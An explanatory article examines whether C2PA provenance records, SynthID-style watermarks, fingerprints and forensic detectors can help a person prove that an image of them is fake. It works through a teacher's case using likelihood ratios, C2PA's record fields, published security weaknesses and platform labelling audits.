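# Can provenance tools help people prove that an image of them is fake?

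## What must a person show when a fake image of them appears?

Provenance tools record where a digital image came from and how it has changed since. The best known is an open standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body. IPTC (2026), a standards organisation for the news media, lists Adobe, the BBC, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Sony among the members of C2PA's steering committee. Cameras, editing programs and AI image generators that follow the standard attach a signed record to the files they produce, and some AI companies also hide a signal in the pixels. Part of the reason for these tools is that people can no longer reliably spot a fake by looking closely. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which participants performed near chance at telling synthetic faces from real portraits,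 and rated the synthetic ones as more trustworthy.

Provenance tools mostly serve people who make or publish images. IPTC gives news organisations three reasons to adopt C2PA: to prove that nobody has modified a file since publication, to attach the publisher's identity, and to add details such as a caption or usage rights. John Collomosse, who leads research on content authenticity at Adobe, told Cooper in an interview for the British computing institute BCS that the standard "allows good actors to prove the authenticity of their content". On this account, politicians who routinely sign their own material also gain some protection against fakes, because a fake presented as theirs will lack the signature.

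The person depicted in a fake, by contrast, did not make the file, has no key that could sign it, and wants to discredit it. Collomosse's point about signatures concerns images presented as coming from someone, so it does not apply to images that only depict them. When a man posts a fake nude of his former partner, nobody expects it to carry her signature, so the lack of one is not evidence that the image is fake. In *Media Integrity and Authentication*, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft, which co-founded C2PA, considered fourteen kinds of harm that provenance records, watermarks and fingerprints might reduce, including defamation, harassment and non-consensual intimate images. For some of these harms, they expected little benefit from any of the methods.

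### Four claims inside one complaint

Someone who says "that picture of me is fake" may be making several claims at once. Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy synthetic visual media*, a review from Tencent, keep synthetic origin, factual truth, attribution and authorisation apart, because each rests on different evidence. For a person depicted, the four come to this:

- Fabrication: someone generated the image or altered it.
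- Event: what the image appears to show did not happen.
- Attribution: a particular person made the image, or shared it.
- Consent: the person depicted did not agree to its making or sharing.

Any of these can be true when another is not. In 2026 Chinese state media reported the detention of a man who had published a video of a bridge collapse in Chongqing. As Wu and colleagues point out, the post already carried a label disclosing that AI had generated the video. The offence was falsely reporting an emergency. A teacher may prove that software made a picture of her drunk in class and still have to answer whether she was drunk in class. Proving that an image is fake removes it as evidence of the event but doesn't affect any other evidence.

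Consent is even more separate from the question of whether an image is real. Wu and colleagues report that, on 11 June 2026, Canada's Privacy Commissioner concluded that X Corp. and xAI had failed to obtain valid consent for using people's personal information to generate sexualised deepfakes with the Grok image generator. The finding concerned permission, not whether the pictures were real. Attribution is usually the hardest of the four to establish from the file alone. A trace in an image may lead to a model, a service or an account, but people share accounts and lose control of them. Jia and colleagues add that the person who publishes an image may not be the one who generated it.

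What a person must show depends on who is deciding and what they are deciding. A platform that receives a report of intimate image abuse (making or sharing sexual images of a person without consent, whether the images are real or synthetic) mainly needs to know that the person did not consent, with some assurance that the person complaining is the one in the picture. If the platform is applying a rule against deceptive media, it needs to know that the image is fabricated. What a court needs to know depends on the case. It needs to know who made the image when a victim sues the maker, and whether the image is fabricated when the other side has offered it as evidence. Employers tend to care about whether their employee did what the picture shows. Families tend to care about that too, and perhaps as much about who made the image. These are tendencies, and the legal rules behind them vary from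 place to place.

### Five kinds of false picture

How the picture came about also changes what the person can hope to show.

When an ordinary photograph is edited into a nude, the face, the pose and perhaps the room are still genuine. The person depicted often posted the original photograph or still has it. The Canadian report cited news estimates that Grok produced about 1.8 million sexualised images after 29 December 2025, though the Commissioner declined to settle on a figure.

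When someone's face is placed on another person's body, the image involves two real people. The event shown may well have happened to the other person, so the complaint of the person whose face was used is closer to "that is not me" than to "that never happened". The person whose body appears may also have a consent claim.

Provenance tools work best when the fake is an altered copy of a published news photograph of a real event. The photographer or agency may have digitally signed the original, and has its own reasons to disown the altered copy.

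A wholly generated scene has no original to compare it with. Wu and colleagues cite a fabricated photograph of Donald Trump kissing an aide, and invented group portraits that linked the New York politician Zohran Mamdani to Jeffrey Epstein. The person depicted must rely on marks that the generator left, forensic traces, or evidence of where they really were. Such marks are sometimes present, and in July 2026 Google's watermark detector helped debunk a hoax photograph of a US senator in hospital.

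Sometimes the photograph is genuine and unedited, but its caption is false. A person who starts by claiming that the image is fabricated will lose, because the claim is untrue. This case is common. Collomosse told Cooper that, according to the human rights organisation WITNESS, most visual misinformation involves neither AI nor editing, and often consists of real material with a false story attached. A valid provenance record can make matters worse, because it confirms that the photograph is real. It helps only if it also contains a date or place that contradicts the caption.

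### What each technology can support

A provenance record is a file's history in a form that software can check. C2PA (2025) calls its version a Content Credential, a structure that holds facts about the file's history and binds them to the file cryptographically. A valid signature shows who or what signed the record and that nobody has tampered with it since. It does not show that the statements in the record are true, and C2PA disclaims any judgement on that. Adoption is voluntary, and the history may have gaps. The Content Authenticity Initiative, the Adobe-founded group that promotes the standard, says in its *Frequently-asked questions* that Content Credentials "don't indicate if an image is fake". The same answer compares an image without credentials to a cereal box without a nutrition label, which gives the shopper no information about the cereal but does not mean that the cereal is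 bad.

A watermark, as meant here, is an invisible signal in the image itself. An encoder slightly changes the pixels, and a matching decoder later checks for those changes. The signal usually carries information about the image's origin, or at least a reference number that leads to it. Young and colleagues note that a watermark withstands more handling than an attached record does, but that detection is probabilistic, so a decoder will sometimes miss a watermark or report one that is not there. SynthID, which Google developed and OpenAI has since adopted for images, is a prominent example.

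A fingerprint is a short code that software computes from an image and stores elsewhere so that the image can be found again. A "hard" fingerprint matches only exact copies, and a "soft" one also matches near copies. The method adds nothing to the file, so it doesn't need the cooperation of whoever made it. But a match shows only that two images resemble each other, and unrelated images occasionally produce the same code. Young and colleagues explain that soft fingerprints also fail when two pictures share one component and differ in the rest. A fingerprint may therefore help trace an altered news photograph to its original, but it will rarely help trace a face swap to the snapshot that supplied the face.

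Forensic detection means judging from an image's content and traces whether someone generated or altered it, without relying on a deliberately added mark. *VendorBench-100* (2026), a comparison of deepfake detectors, describes it as the only option for the large amount of content that has no such mark. The result is only an estimate, and Jia and colleagues warn that an image that tests negative may still have come from a generator the detector does not recognize, while a positive result reveals little about source or intent.

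| Technology | Fabrication | Event | Attribution | Consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provenance record | Yes, if the record survives and lists an AI tool or the edit | Indirectly, if a signed original shows a different scene | The signer, often a product or an organisation | No |
| Watermark | Yes, if a participating generator made the image and the mark is still readable | No | The service; an account only with the service's own logs | No |
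| Fingerprint | Indirectly, by finding an earlier version to compare | Indirectly, by finding the original or an older posting of the same photograph | Finds copies, which may lead to accounts | No, though it helps to find copies for removal |
| Forensic detection | Yes, as a probability | No | Sometimes the type of generator | No |

The consent column is empty because consent depends on what people agreed between themselves, which the pixels do not show. Messages or a written permission might help establish whether the person consented, but the main evidence will often be their own word.

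### Who has to prove it, and how much a finding counts

The burden of proof is the duty to produce evidence on a point and to persuade whoever decides it. It matters most when the evidence is inconclusive, because whoever bears the burden then loses. If an inspection can't settle whether a picture is fake, the person depicted loses if they had to prove it fake, but wins if the person relying on it had to prove it genuine.

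*Verifiable Provenance and Watermarking for Generative AI* (Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Abdullayeva, 2026) notes that the burden of proof varies between bodies of law, and that courts first decide whether to admit digital evidence and then how much weight to give it. An employer holding an informal meeting may have no such rules, and a family has none. In those settings, the burden probably falls by default on the person depicted, because people see the picture before they hear the denial, and it looks like evidence.

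Weight is where the likelihood ratio comes in. It is the probability of a finding if the image is fake, divided by the probability of the same finding if the image is genuine. A ratio above 1 favours fakery, a ratio below 1 favours genuineness, and a ratio of exactly 1 means that the finding is worthless. Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Abdullayeva give the example of a test that succeeds 99% of the time and raises a false alarm 1% of the time, for a ratio of about 99. To apply the ratio, multiply the odds one held before:

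odds after = likelihood ratio × odds before

The same rule in probabilities, with *L* for the ratio and *P* for the starting belief that the image is fake, is:

new belief = *L* × *P* / (*L* × *P* + 1 − *P*)

Someone who starts out 50% sure that an image is fake and sees an alarm with a ratio of 99 should end up 99% sure. But the result depends heavily on the starting point. Jia and colleagues give the example of a stream of images of which 1% are synthetic, and a detector that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Only about 48% of the flagged images are synthetic, even though the ratio is 90. In a dispute over one image, the starting probability is higher than 1% because someone has already objected to the image. How much higher depends on how credible that person is, which a detector can't measure.

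### When a check finds nothing

Suppose, using invented figures, that 40% of fakes carry a readable watermark and genuine photographs never do. A teacher says that a picture of her is fake. Her head teacher starts by assuming a 50% chance that it is, then runs the image through a watermark checker.

If the checker finds a mark, the picture is proved fake, since no genuine photograph has one. But it finds no mark in 60% of fakes and 100% of genuine photographs, so a result of no mark has a likelihood ratio of 0.6. Even odds become 0.6 to 1, and the head's belief that the picture is fake drops from 50% to 0.6 / 1.6, or 37.5%, even though the teacher told the truth and the test was fair.

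The head has reasoned sensibly, and the check helps truthful people on average. Across everyone truthful in her position, the average belief in their favour rises from 50% to 62.5%. Four in ten are completely vindicated, but the other six in ten are believed less than they were before the check. Wider use of watermarks would shrink that second group but leave its members worse off. If 80% of fakes carried a mark, finding none would lower the head's belief that she is telling the truth to about 17%.

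The result depends heavily on which fakes the 40% describes. Some generators add no mark, and someone who sets out to humiliate a colleague may well use one of them. If only 5% of fakes of the relevant kind carry a readable mark, the ratio is 0.95 and the head's belief that the image is fake barely falls, to 48.7%. A head who applied the 40% figure to such an image would be unfair to the teacher, underestimating the chance that it is fake by about eleven percentage points. The assumption that genuine photographs carry no AI mark is also doubtful. Young and colleagues discuss a real photograph that carries an accurate AI mark because of one trivial AI edit, so even a positive result may need a second look.

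Jia and colleagues treat a missing mark as inconclusive. That seems right as a working rule, because in practice nobody knows the true percentage. The maker may never have added a mark, or the image may have lost it in circulation. But an inconclusive finding can still change what people believe, and in this example it makes them less likely to believe the person telling the truth.

The absence of an AI company's watermark in the example makes the picture seem more likely to be real, but the absence of a camera's or publisher's credential would make it seem less likely. IPTC anticipates that audiences may increasingly treat content without provenance information with suspicion. That suspicion could help the teacher against a fake without credentials, but it could also hurt her if she responds with her own photographs of the day and her phone attached no credentials to them. C2PA (2024), in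 an assessment of the harms that its own standard might cause, lists an "implied falsehood" around media that lack credentials and the possibility that individuals will be unable to contest an inaccurate or misleading result. It rates both harms as high in severity and likelihood.

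## Does C2PA record anything that helps the person in the picture?

C2PA published version 1.0 of its standard in December 2021 and has revised it about twice a year since. The January 2026 edition, C2PA's *Content Credentials* (2026), contains more than 240 pages of rules for the cameras, editing programs and AI services that write provenance records. The person depicted writes nothing in the record, so its usefulness to her depends on the information those tools are required to include and any optional information they add.

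Suppose one of the teacher's colleagues copies her portrait from the school's website, uploads it to an AI image editor that follows the C2PA standard, and asks for a picture of her drunk in a classroom. The editor returns the picture with a Content Credential attached.

### Building the record

The editor first records the material it used. In C2PA, each source is an "ingredient", which can be a parent (the new file derives from it), a component (the new file contains it) or an input (it was used in a computation, such as running an AI model). The editor might record the portrait as the parent of an edited image or as an input to a newly generated one, depending on how the company built the editor.

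An ingredient entry can hold a title (often the file's name), a description and a thumbnail. It can also hold the prompt. A worked example in the May 2025 edition of C2PA's *Content Credentials* stores the prompt "pirate with bird on shoulder". If the portrait already had a credential, the editor normally copies that into the new file too, so the fake would contain the original photographer's signed record.

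This may be the most useful part of the record for the teacher. A thumbnail of her staff portrait, with the same face at the same angle, would probably do more to convince her head teacher than any probability from a detector. The prompt would be even better, because it would show what the colleague asked for. But both are optional. In the current form of the entry, the editor must state only the relationship between the ingredient and the new file.

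Every ordinary C2PA record must also contain a list of actions. Since version 2.1, released in September 2024, that list must include either "created" or "opened". Each action can include the software's name, a time, and a "digital source type", a term from a fixed vocabulary that IPTC maintains. The term "trained algorithmic media" means that an AI model generated the content. This statement, which comes from the company whose software made the picture, is the one that supports a claim that the picture is fake.

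An action can also mark which region of the image it changed. If the editor recorded that it replaced everything except the face, the teacher could show which part of the picture was hers. The editor can also mark its list of actions as complete. If it doesn't, C2PA allows a reader to assume that unlisted edits took place.

C2PA calls all of these statements "assertions". The editor then ties them to the image with hashes. A hash is a short code computed from data in such a way that changing even one bit of the data produces a different code. One assertion contains a hash of the image file. A further structure, called the claim, lists the hashes of all the assertions, and the editor signs the claim with a private key:

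signature → claim → hashes of the assertions → hash of the image file

If the colleague later retouches the picture, the file no longer matches the hash in the assertion. If he changes the assertion to fit, the assertion no longer matches the claim, and he can't re-sign the claim without the key. So the teacher can rely on the record as evidence of what the editor wrote at the time, if the rest of the system works as intended.

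### Whose signature is it?

The signature comes with a certificate, a file in which a certificate authority vouches that a key belongs to a particular signer. C2PA keeps a list of the authorities it accepts. Software that checks credentials, called a validator, can give a record three positive verdicts. "Well-formed" means that the record follows the format. "Valid" adds that the signature checks out. "Trusted" adds that the certificate leads back to an authority the validator accepts. The teacher should look for "trusted", because a "valid" record may come from someone C2PA hasn't vetted.

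In the teacher's case the signer is the AI company, so the record identifies the company and need not name the colleague anywhere. Early versions of C2PA had a field for the people who performed each action and a way to attach their digital identity documents. Version 2.0, released in January 2024, removed both and redefined signers as hardware and software, a change that C2PA itself described as philosophical.

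One reason to leave out people's identities is that a field exposing the teacher's colleague would also expose someone who photographs police violence. The World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* notes that some users want creators' identities permanently attached to their work, while some creators don't want to be identified at all.

The signer also may not vouch for everything in the record. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Writing assertions and actions* explains that software can mark an assertion as "gathered", meaning it came from elsewhere and the signer does not vouch for it. The standard example is information that a person types in. If the colleague typed "staff room, 12 March" into a caption box, the signature would protect those words from later changes, but the company would not be confirming them.

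Finally, the editor may ask an independent time-stamping authority to countersign the signature. This timestamp shows that the file existed by a certain moment. It can't show when the pictured scene took place or help prove that a picture didn't exist earlier. But if the teacher's original portrait carried a timestamp, she could show that the portrait existed months before the supposed incident. The time listed beside an individual action is weaker evidence, and C2PA describes it as untrusted.

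### What can disappear from the record, and what can't

When someone opens the fake in another program that follows the standard, that program may remove some assertions from the older record, which C2PA calls redaction. The program must note what kind of information it removed, and it must not remove the list of actions or the hash of the image. So redaction could remove the portrait's thumbnail, but the statement that AI generated the picture should survive.

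Redaction can also help the teacher. Suppose a local newspaper reports on the case and blurs the fake before printing it. If the newspaper's software adds a thumbnail of the original file, the blurred version will contain a small unblurred copy, which would repeat the abuse if the image is intimate. The standard allows the newspaper to redact the thumbnail, and lists the presence of personal information as one of four predefined reasons, along with invalid data, trade secrets and government confidentiality. But whoever makes the new version of the file decides whether to redact it, and the teacher can't remove anything from copies that other people hold.

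### Consent and objection

C2PA defines about twenty standard assertions, and none of them records whether the person in a picture agreed to it.

Several features come close. After version 2.0 dropped human identities, a separate body, the Creator Assertions Working Group (CAWG), took up assertions that let people and organisations describe their part in a work. These are for a "named actor", which CAWG (2025) defines as an individual or organisation involved in creating the content. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Reading CAWG identity assertions* likewise describes the identity assertion as a way to document a creator's role. A model who posed for a photograph might qualify, but the teacher does not, having had no part in making the fake.

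CAWG has one assertion about permission, the *Training and Data Mining Assertion* (2024), which lets someone in the production process state whether others may use the file to train AI models. That person doesn't have to be the one in the picture.

CAWG's *Metadata Assertion* includes a field for the person depicted, "PersonInImage", which contains an invented woman's name in the sample record for a photograph at the Golden Gate Bridge. The record can identify the person but not show whether she consented. For a victim of intimate image abuse, attaching her name to the file could do more harm than good.

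The standard allows custom assertions, so a studio could record that a performer had signed a release, and people around CAWG have proposed fuller consent records for performers. These would help someone whose likeness a studio handles under contract, but they would do little against a colleague with a grudge who makes a fake image, because the colleague would either leave the field empty or fill it in falsely.

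In principle, the teacher could add her own objection. C2PA lets a later signer attach new assertions without changing the image, and it lets records be stored outside the file in an online repository. She could obtain a certificate, sign a statement that she never agreed to the picture, and attach it to her copy. But the copies already in circulation would stay the same, and nothing in them would prompt a validator to look for her statement. She would also need a certificate that validators accept, and C2PA's own trust list is meant for hardware and software.

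The gap seems to follow from who C2PA had in mind. Its guidance on displaying credentials rests on a study of four groups: consumers, creators, publishers, and verifiers or investigators. WITNESS's *Embedding Human Rights in Technical Standards* (2025), which draws on the organisation's own participation, describes C2PA as a coalition of mainly technology and news media companies, and treats civil society participation and thorough harm assessments as two of its main lessons. C2PA did carry out such an assessment and kept updating it. But its examples of the users and stakeholders whose concerns shaped its list of harms are media organisations, citizen journalists and human rights defenders, who mostly need others to believe their own pictures.

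The follow-up document, C2PA's *Due Diligence Actions*, does acknowledge that accreditation systems tend to favour professionals and exclude people without credentials of their own, a problem that affects the teacher. Its response, in the specification, is continued assessment and feedback from diverse groups. That is reasonable for a standards body, but it gives her nothing to use in a dispute.

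### Can the teacher rely on a validator's verdict?

Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* that the cryptography often doesn't work as intended, though the example so far has assumed that it does. The team, mostly from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, with one member from the US National Security Agency, examined version 2.2 of the specification, a selection of validators, and the programme through which C2PA certifies products. They also carried out what they describe as the first formal-methods analysis of C2PA's core protocols, modelling the exchanges mathematically to find out what an attacker could do.

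Researchers who analyzed C2PA read it as making only two security promises: validators can detect tampering with the record, and they can detect changes to the protected parts of the file. The researchers argue that a system of this kind also needs agreement on timestamps, consistent verdicts between validators, and protection for the whole file. They found that C2PA met none of these five requirements.

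Nothing in the signed data refers to the timestamp, so an attacker can replace it without detection. Validators then display the new date with no warning that it may not be the original. If the teacher's defence depends on her portrait being older than the fake, the other side can argue that the portrait's timestamp may have been replaced.

**Revoked certificates.** When a signing key is no longer safe, the issuer can revoke its certificate. Adam Horshack showed that a Nikon Z6 III camera could be made to sign an AI image, and Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. Months later, Adobe's checking tool still reported the image's signature as valid. Another tool, Verifieddit, reported it as invalid, but neither tool mentioned the revocation.

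This is the most worrying result for a person depicted, because it concerns a fake that comes with a record of a real camera. In a dispute, that record would count heavily against someone who truthfully says the image is fake. The weakness comes partly from C2PA's decision to make revocation checks optional out of concern for privacy. A sample validation report in its specification lists this check as "skipped". C2PA might also reply that it aims to establish whether a certificate was valid at the time of signing, so an image signed before the revocation could properly pass. That would not help the person in the image much, because the camera was just as capable of signing a fake before Nikon revoked the certificate.

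Other files have produced disagreements like the one over the Nikon image. Golaszewski and colleagues found that widely used validators could give opposite results on the same file, including on whether AI had generated it. The teacher and her head teacher could therefore both check the picture in good faith and get different answers.

**Location.** The standard allows a tool to leave parts of a file, such as metadata, out of the hash, and Google's Pixel 10 Pro left out GPS data. Researchers changed the location in a signed photograph, and a certified validator displayed the false location without a warning. This matters most when a genuine photograph has a false caption. The correct location would still contradict the caption, but the other side could fairly argue that someone might have changed it.

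A C2PA record stays valid after its certificate expires only if someone has added a trusted timestamp in time, and timestamps are optional. The specification describes a signed photograph's record as remaining valid indefinitely, which is true only of records with such a timestamp. An image from a pilot project by Arizona's Secretary of State passed validation in January 2025 and failed a year later, although the file had not changed. An employment dispute can easily last longer than a year, so anyone who finds a helpful credential should save the file and the validator's full report straight away.

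These findings show what an attacker could do but don't measure how often anyone does it, and they matter more for some uses of a credential than for others. Most of the attacks help someone make a fake look genuine. A record saying that AI generated the picture would defeat that purpose, so there is little reason to forge one unless someone wants to discredit a genuine photograph. I would therefore count a trusted record that declares an AI source heavily in the teacher's favour, and count a record that supports the picture's authenticity much less heavily against her. Golaszewski and colleagues are stricter and advise against relying on C2PA at all yet for legal evidence or journalism.

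### C2PA's response

C2PA does not appear to have answered the study directly. It had replied to earlier critics in September 2025, defending its certificates as a technique in use for more than thirty years. The same reply recommended that tools store proof of a certificate's status at signing, and presented the certification programme as a source of public confidence. C2PA describes a programme with evidence of conformance and detailed security requirements, while Golaszewski and colleagues describe certification based largely on self-reporting, with no examination of how the product works or of its source code. They may differ partly because they mean different products. C2PA's most detailed requirements are for software that creates credentials, while Golaszewski and colleagues object to the lack of security requirements for validators.

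According to Golaszewski and colleagues, the Pixel 10 Pro and version 2.3 of the specification adopted some of their suggestions. For instance, version 2.3 lets a tool record which version of the standard it used; they had named the lack of that information as one cause of contradictory verdicts. But it also lets more kinds of hashing leave parts of a file unprotected. Version 2.4, released in April 2026, addressed none of their concerns.

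### Does the credential reach anyone?

The record helps only if it is still available when someone checks the image. C2PA acknowledges that platforms may routinely remove or corrupt it, often because they resize or recompress each upload, which changes the file and breaks the link to its hash. A screenshot also loses the record because it is a new file. C2PA's remedy is to keep a copy of the record in a repository and find it through a watermark or fingerprint.

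Few images have a C2PA record to lose. IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* reports that of the 6,845 images its Metawatch crawler had collected by July 2026, 15 carried one, or 0.22%. If ordinary photographs are similar, a missing credential is almost no evidence against them, and the school's head has no reason to distrust the teacher's own photographs of the day because they lack one.

AI-generated images are different because several of the largest generators now attach machine-readable labels by default. Three tests have looked at what platforms do with these labels. In October 2025 the Washington Post uploaded a video made with Sora, OpenAI's video generator, to eight platforms with its credentials attached. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was not real, and they had to open the description to see the notice. One video can't give a reliable labelling rate for any platform, but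 this one should have been easy to label.

Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, ran a larger audit the same year. Over three weeks it published 516 posts containing AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, which had all promised to label such content. The platforms labelled 169 (33%). Pinterest did best, at 55%. TikTok labelled only content made with its own AI tool, and Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own generators. Meta, Pinterest and TikTok did not dispute the results.

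In March 2026 Indicator repeated the exercise with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. Every platform except Instagram had improved. IPTC then worked out why the results differed so much:

| Platform | Share labelled, March 2026 | Whose content it recognised |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | All of Google's and OpenAI's, none of Meta's |
| Pinterest | 67% | OpenAI's and Meta's, but not Google's |
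| YouTube | About half | All of OpenAI's, none of Meta's |
| TikTok | About a third | None of Meta's |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105 images) | Some of Meta's |

These results depend on where each company puts its label and where each platform looks. OpenAI and Google put it in a C2PA record, but they use different versions of the standard, and Pinterest could read only OpenAI's. Meta, which sits on C2PA's steering committee, uses the same IPTC term but writes it in the file's ordinary metadata. LinkedIn seems to check only C2PA records, while Instagram seems to check only ordinary metadata. Ordinary metadata carries no signature, so even when Meta's label survives, it gives the person depicted weaker proof than a signed record would.

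These rates are probably kinder than what a victim would meet, since Indicator used only well-known generators and had no wish to deceive anyone.

The audits counted visible labels, but a platform may have C2PA data that it doesn't display. Andy Parsons of Adobe, a leading figure in C2PA, told Indicator that many platforms read this data but sometimes use it only internally. A person who reports a fake could ask the platform whether the uploaded file had a credential, even if the public post shows none, though the platform may not have to answer.

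### When a credential helps

A credential helps the person in the picture if the image generator attached it, the file reached the decision-maker intact, and the decision-maker had a tool that could read it. All three must happen, so the chance of success can be low even when each step is plausible on its own.

The audits allow a rough estimate of how much a missing label reveals. Suppose that half of all fakes like the teacher's come from generators that label their output (an invented figure), and that genuine photographs never receive an AI label. LinkedIn, which labelled 67% of Indicator's sample, would then label about 34% of such fakes, and Instagram would label 7%. A head teacher who initially thought a picture was 50% likely to be fake, and then saw no label, should lower that estimate to about 40% on LinkedIn but only to 48% on Instagram. A missing label is therefore weak evidence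 that a picture is real on LinkedIn and almost no evidence on Instagram.

The teacher can improve her odds by looking for an earlier copy, since the social media post is probably the worst place to check. The best copy is the file the colleague first downloaded from the editor, and someone he sent it to directly may still have it with the record intact. If she can get that file, she should run it through more than one validator. A trusted signature from the AI company, with a declared AI source and perhaps a thumbnail of her own staff portrait, would convince most people that the image is fake, but it wouldn't show who made it or whether she consented.

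## Can a hidden watermark prove that an image is fake?

A screenshot discards a C2PA record but often leaves a watermark readable. If the teacher's colleague made his fake with a tool that adds a watermark, she may be able to show that AI was involved even if her only copy has passed through several phones. She would learn less from it than from a full C2PA record, because a watermark usually identifies the company whose software generated or edited the picture but doesn't contain the prompt or a thumbnail of her staff portrait.

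### How a detector decides

*SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's watermark, which uses a pair of neural networks. The encoder adds the mark to finished pictures, and the decoder gives any picture a score, which is high if the picture seems to contain the mark. During training, the developers crop, compress and recolour the marked pictures so that the decoder learns to find the mark after ordinary handling. They also limit how much the encoder may change a picture, because a stronger mark would be easier to find but people might notice it.

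The score is only a number, so the developers must choose a threshold above which the tool reports a watermark. A toy example, which is not how SynthID works, shows what depends on that choice. Suppose a generator hides the same 64 bits in every picture it makes. The detector reads 64 bits from whatever picture it receives, and reports a watermark if at least 52 of them match. In an unmarked picture each bit matches by luck half the time, like a coin toss, so the chance of a false alarm is:

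P(52 or more matches) = [C(64,52) + C(64,53) + … + C(64,64)] / 2⁶⁴ ≈ 0.00000023

Here C(64,52) is the number of ways to choose 52 bits out of 64. The result is about 2.3 in 10 million.

If heavy compression damages a marked picture so that the detector reads each bit correctly only 80% of the time, the picture passes the test about 48% of the time. Lowering the threshold to 48 bits would raise that to 87%, but would make false alarms about 170 times as common, at roughly 39 in a million.

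With the threshold at 52, a match is about two million times as likely in one of these damaged pictures as in an unmarked one. The teacher's fake may not have come from this generator. If only 5% of fakes like hers did, the likelihood ratio for a match would drop to about 100,000, which is still overwhelming evidence. The ratio for no match would be 0.98, which is almost worthless as evidence because most fakes wouldn't carry the mark anyway.

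Gowal and colleagues note that the bits a real decoder reads from unmarked pictures usually don't behave like fair coin tosses, so they set the threshold by running the decoder on many pictures they know are unmarked. They also run it on marked pictures, which lets the tool give no verdict when the score is unclear. Their published tests allow one false alarm in 1,000, far more than the toy detector does. A positive result at that rate still has a likelihood ratio of nearly 1,000, enough to move a head teacher from 50% to 99.9% sure that the picture carries a mark from AI software.

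These rates cover only accidental matches. They leave out marks planted on purpose and mistakes in the software that reports the detector's result to the user, both of which have turned out to matter.

### Which marks can a person check?

On 20 November 2025, Google opened SynthID checks to the public, letting people upload an image to Gemini, its chatbot, and ask whether Google's AI had made it (Kohli and Richardson, 2025, *How we're bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app*). Google extended the checks to its search engine and Chrome browser in May 2026. *Google expands AI content checks across Search & Chrome* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the company had by then marked more than 100 billion images and videos.

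OpenAI followed on 19 May 2026. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) announced that images from ChatGPT, its coding tool Codex and its developer interface would carry SynthID as well as C2PA records, and introduced a public page for checking both. Meta and TikTok released detectors over the summer. EBU (2026), the association of European public broadcasters, compared them:

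| Public tool | What it reads | Files accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini | SynthID from Google's tools, and compatible Content Credentials from any company | Images, video, audio |
| OpenAI's checking page | SynthID and Content Credentials from OpenAI's tools | Images, audio, PDFs |
| Meta's detector | Content Seal, Meta's own watermark | Images, video, audio |
| TikTok's detector | Watermarks and C2PA data from ByteDance tools such as TikTok and CapCut | Images, video |

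Google and OpenAI both use the name SynthID, which can mislead people. According to *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*, Google's help page for the Gemini check, Gemini recognises only the marks from Google's own tools. If the colleague used ChatGPT and the head teacher asks Gemini, the watermark check will find nothing, even though the picture contains a SynthID mark. The teacher usually won't know which generator the colleague used, so she needs to try every checking tool.

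The companies also describe a negative result differently. Google's help page tells users that if Gemini finds no SynthID mark, the image "wasn't created or edited by Google AI". That is too strong, because Google acknowledges further down the page that a mark may become undetectable after many alterations. OpenAI is more careful. *Content provenance*, its guide for developers, describes a negative result as an absence of evidence and lists reasons an OpenAI image might lack a readable mark, including that it came from an older model or that its watermark was damaged. If the other side in a dispute produces a negative result from Gemini, the teacher can quote Google's caveat.

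Google says results are often unclear because the picture has too little detail to hold a mark or because the edit was too small. If the colleague had used Google's editor only to add a bottle to the teacher's hand in a real photograph, the change might have been too small to leave a detectable mark, even though it changed what the picture appeared to show.

A positive result doesn't identify the colleague either. OpenAI tells users in its guide not to infer an account or an individual creator from it. The result may include which model generated the picture and when. The time might help an employer's investigation, but the teacher would need other evidence to link it to a person.

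Another drawback of these checks is that victims of intimate image abuse must upload the picture to a technology company. OpenAI offers an option to keep no data, but according to its guide, that option doesn't cover checks made through its developer interface. Google also limits users to about ten image checks a day, which is enough for a single complaint but not for a victim with dozens of different fakes.

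### Fakes that never had a mark

*Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (Nemecek, He and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey by Rijsbosch and colleagues in which only 38% of AI image generators had adequate watermarking. The share of AI images with adequate watermarking may differ, because a few large companies produce a great many of them. Neither figure is the share of abusive fakes that carry a watermark, which is what the head of the teacher's school would need to know.

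That share may be much lower, because many abusive fakes come from tools outside the large companies' control. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it on their own computer and choose whether it adds a mark. Stable Diffusion XL, a widely used open-weight image generator, has a built-in watermark, but Nemecek and colleagues turned it off so that it wouldn't interfere with the one they were testing. Young and colleagues at Microsoft state that malicious content from open-source models will not carry these disclosures.

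It is less clear whether nudification apps, which turn an ordinary photograph into a fake nude, add a watermark. Nobody appears to have published a test of which ones do, and none of the four public detectors is designed to read a watermark from an independent app. An app's operator could build it on an open-weight model and leave the watermark out, and a business that sells non-consensual nudes has little reason to make them traceable. If a fake nude's origin is unknown, a negative result from all four detectors should therefore barely change anyone's view of whether it is fake. A positive result would still be strong evidence that it is, and such a result is plausible because Grok, a mainstream company's tool, has produced sexualised images.

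### What the law now requires

California's AI Transparency Act and the transparency rules in Article 50 of the EU AI Act both began to apply on 2 August 2026. They place duties on the companies that supply AI generators, and neither requires the person depicted to prove anything first.

The California law covers companies whose generators have at least a million monthly users. As Young and colleagues summarise it, these companies must put a hidden disclosure in every image their systems generate or alter, giving the company's name, the system's version and the date. They must also offer users a visible label and give the public a tool that detects content from their systems. The hidden disclosure must be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", as far as technically feasible. Young and colleagues doubt that anyone can meet that standard against a skilled attacker.

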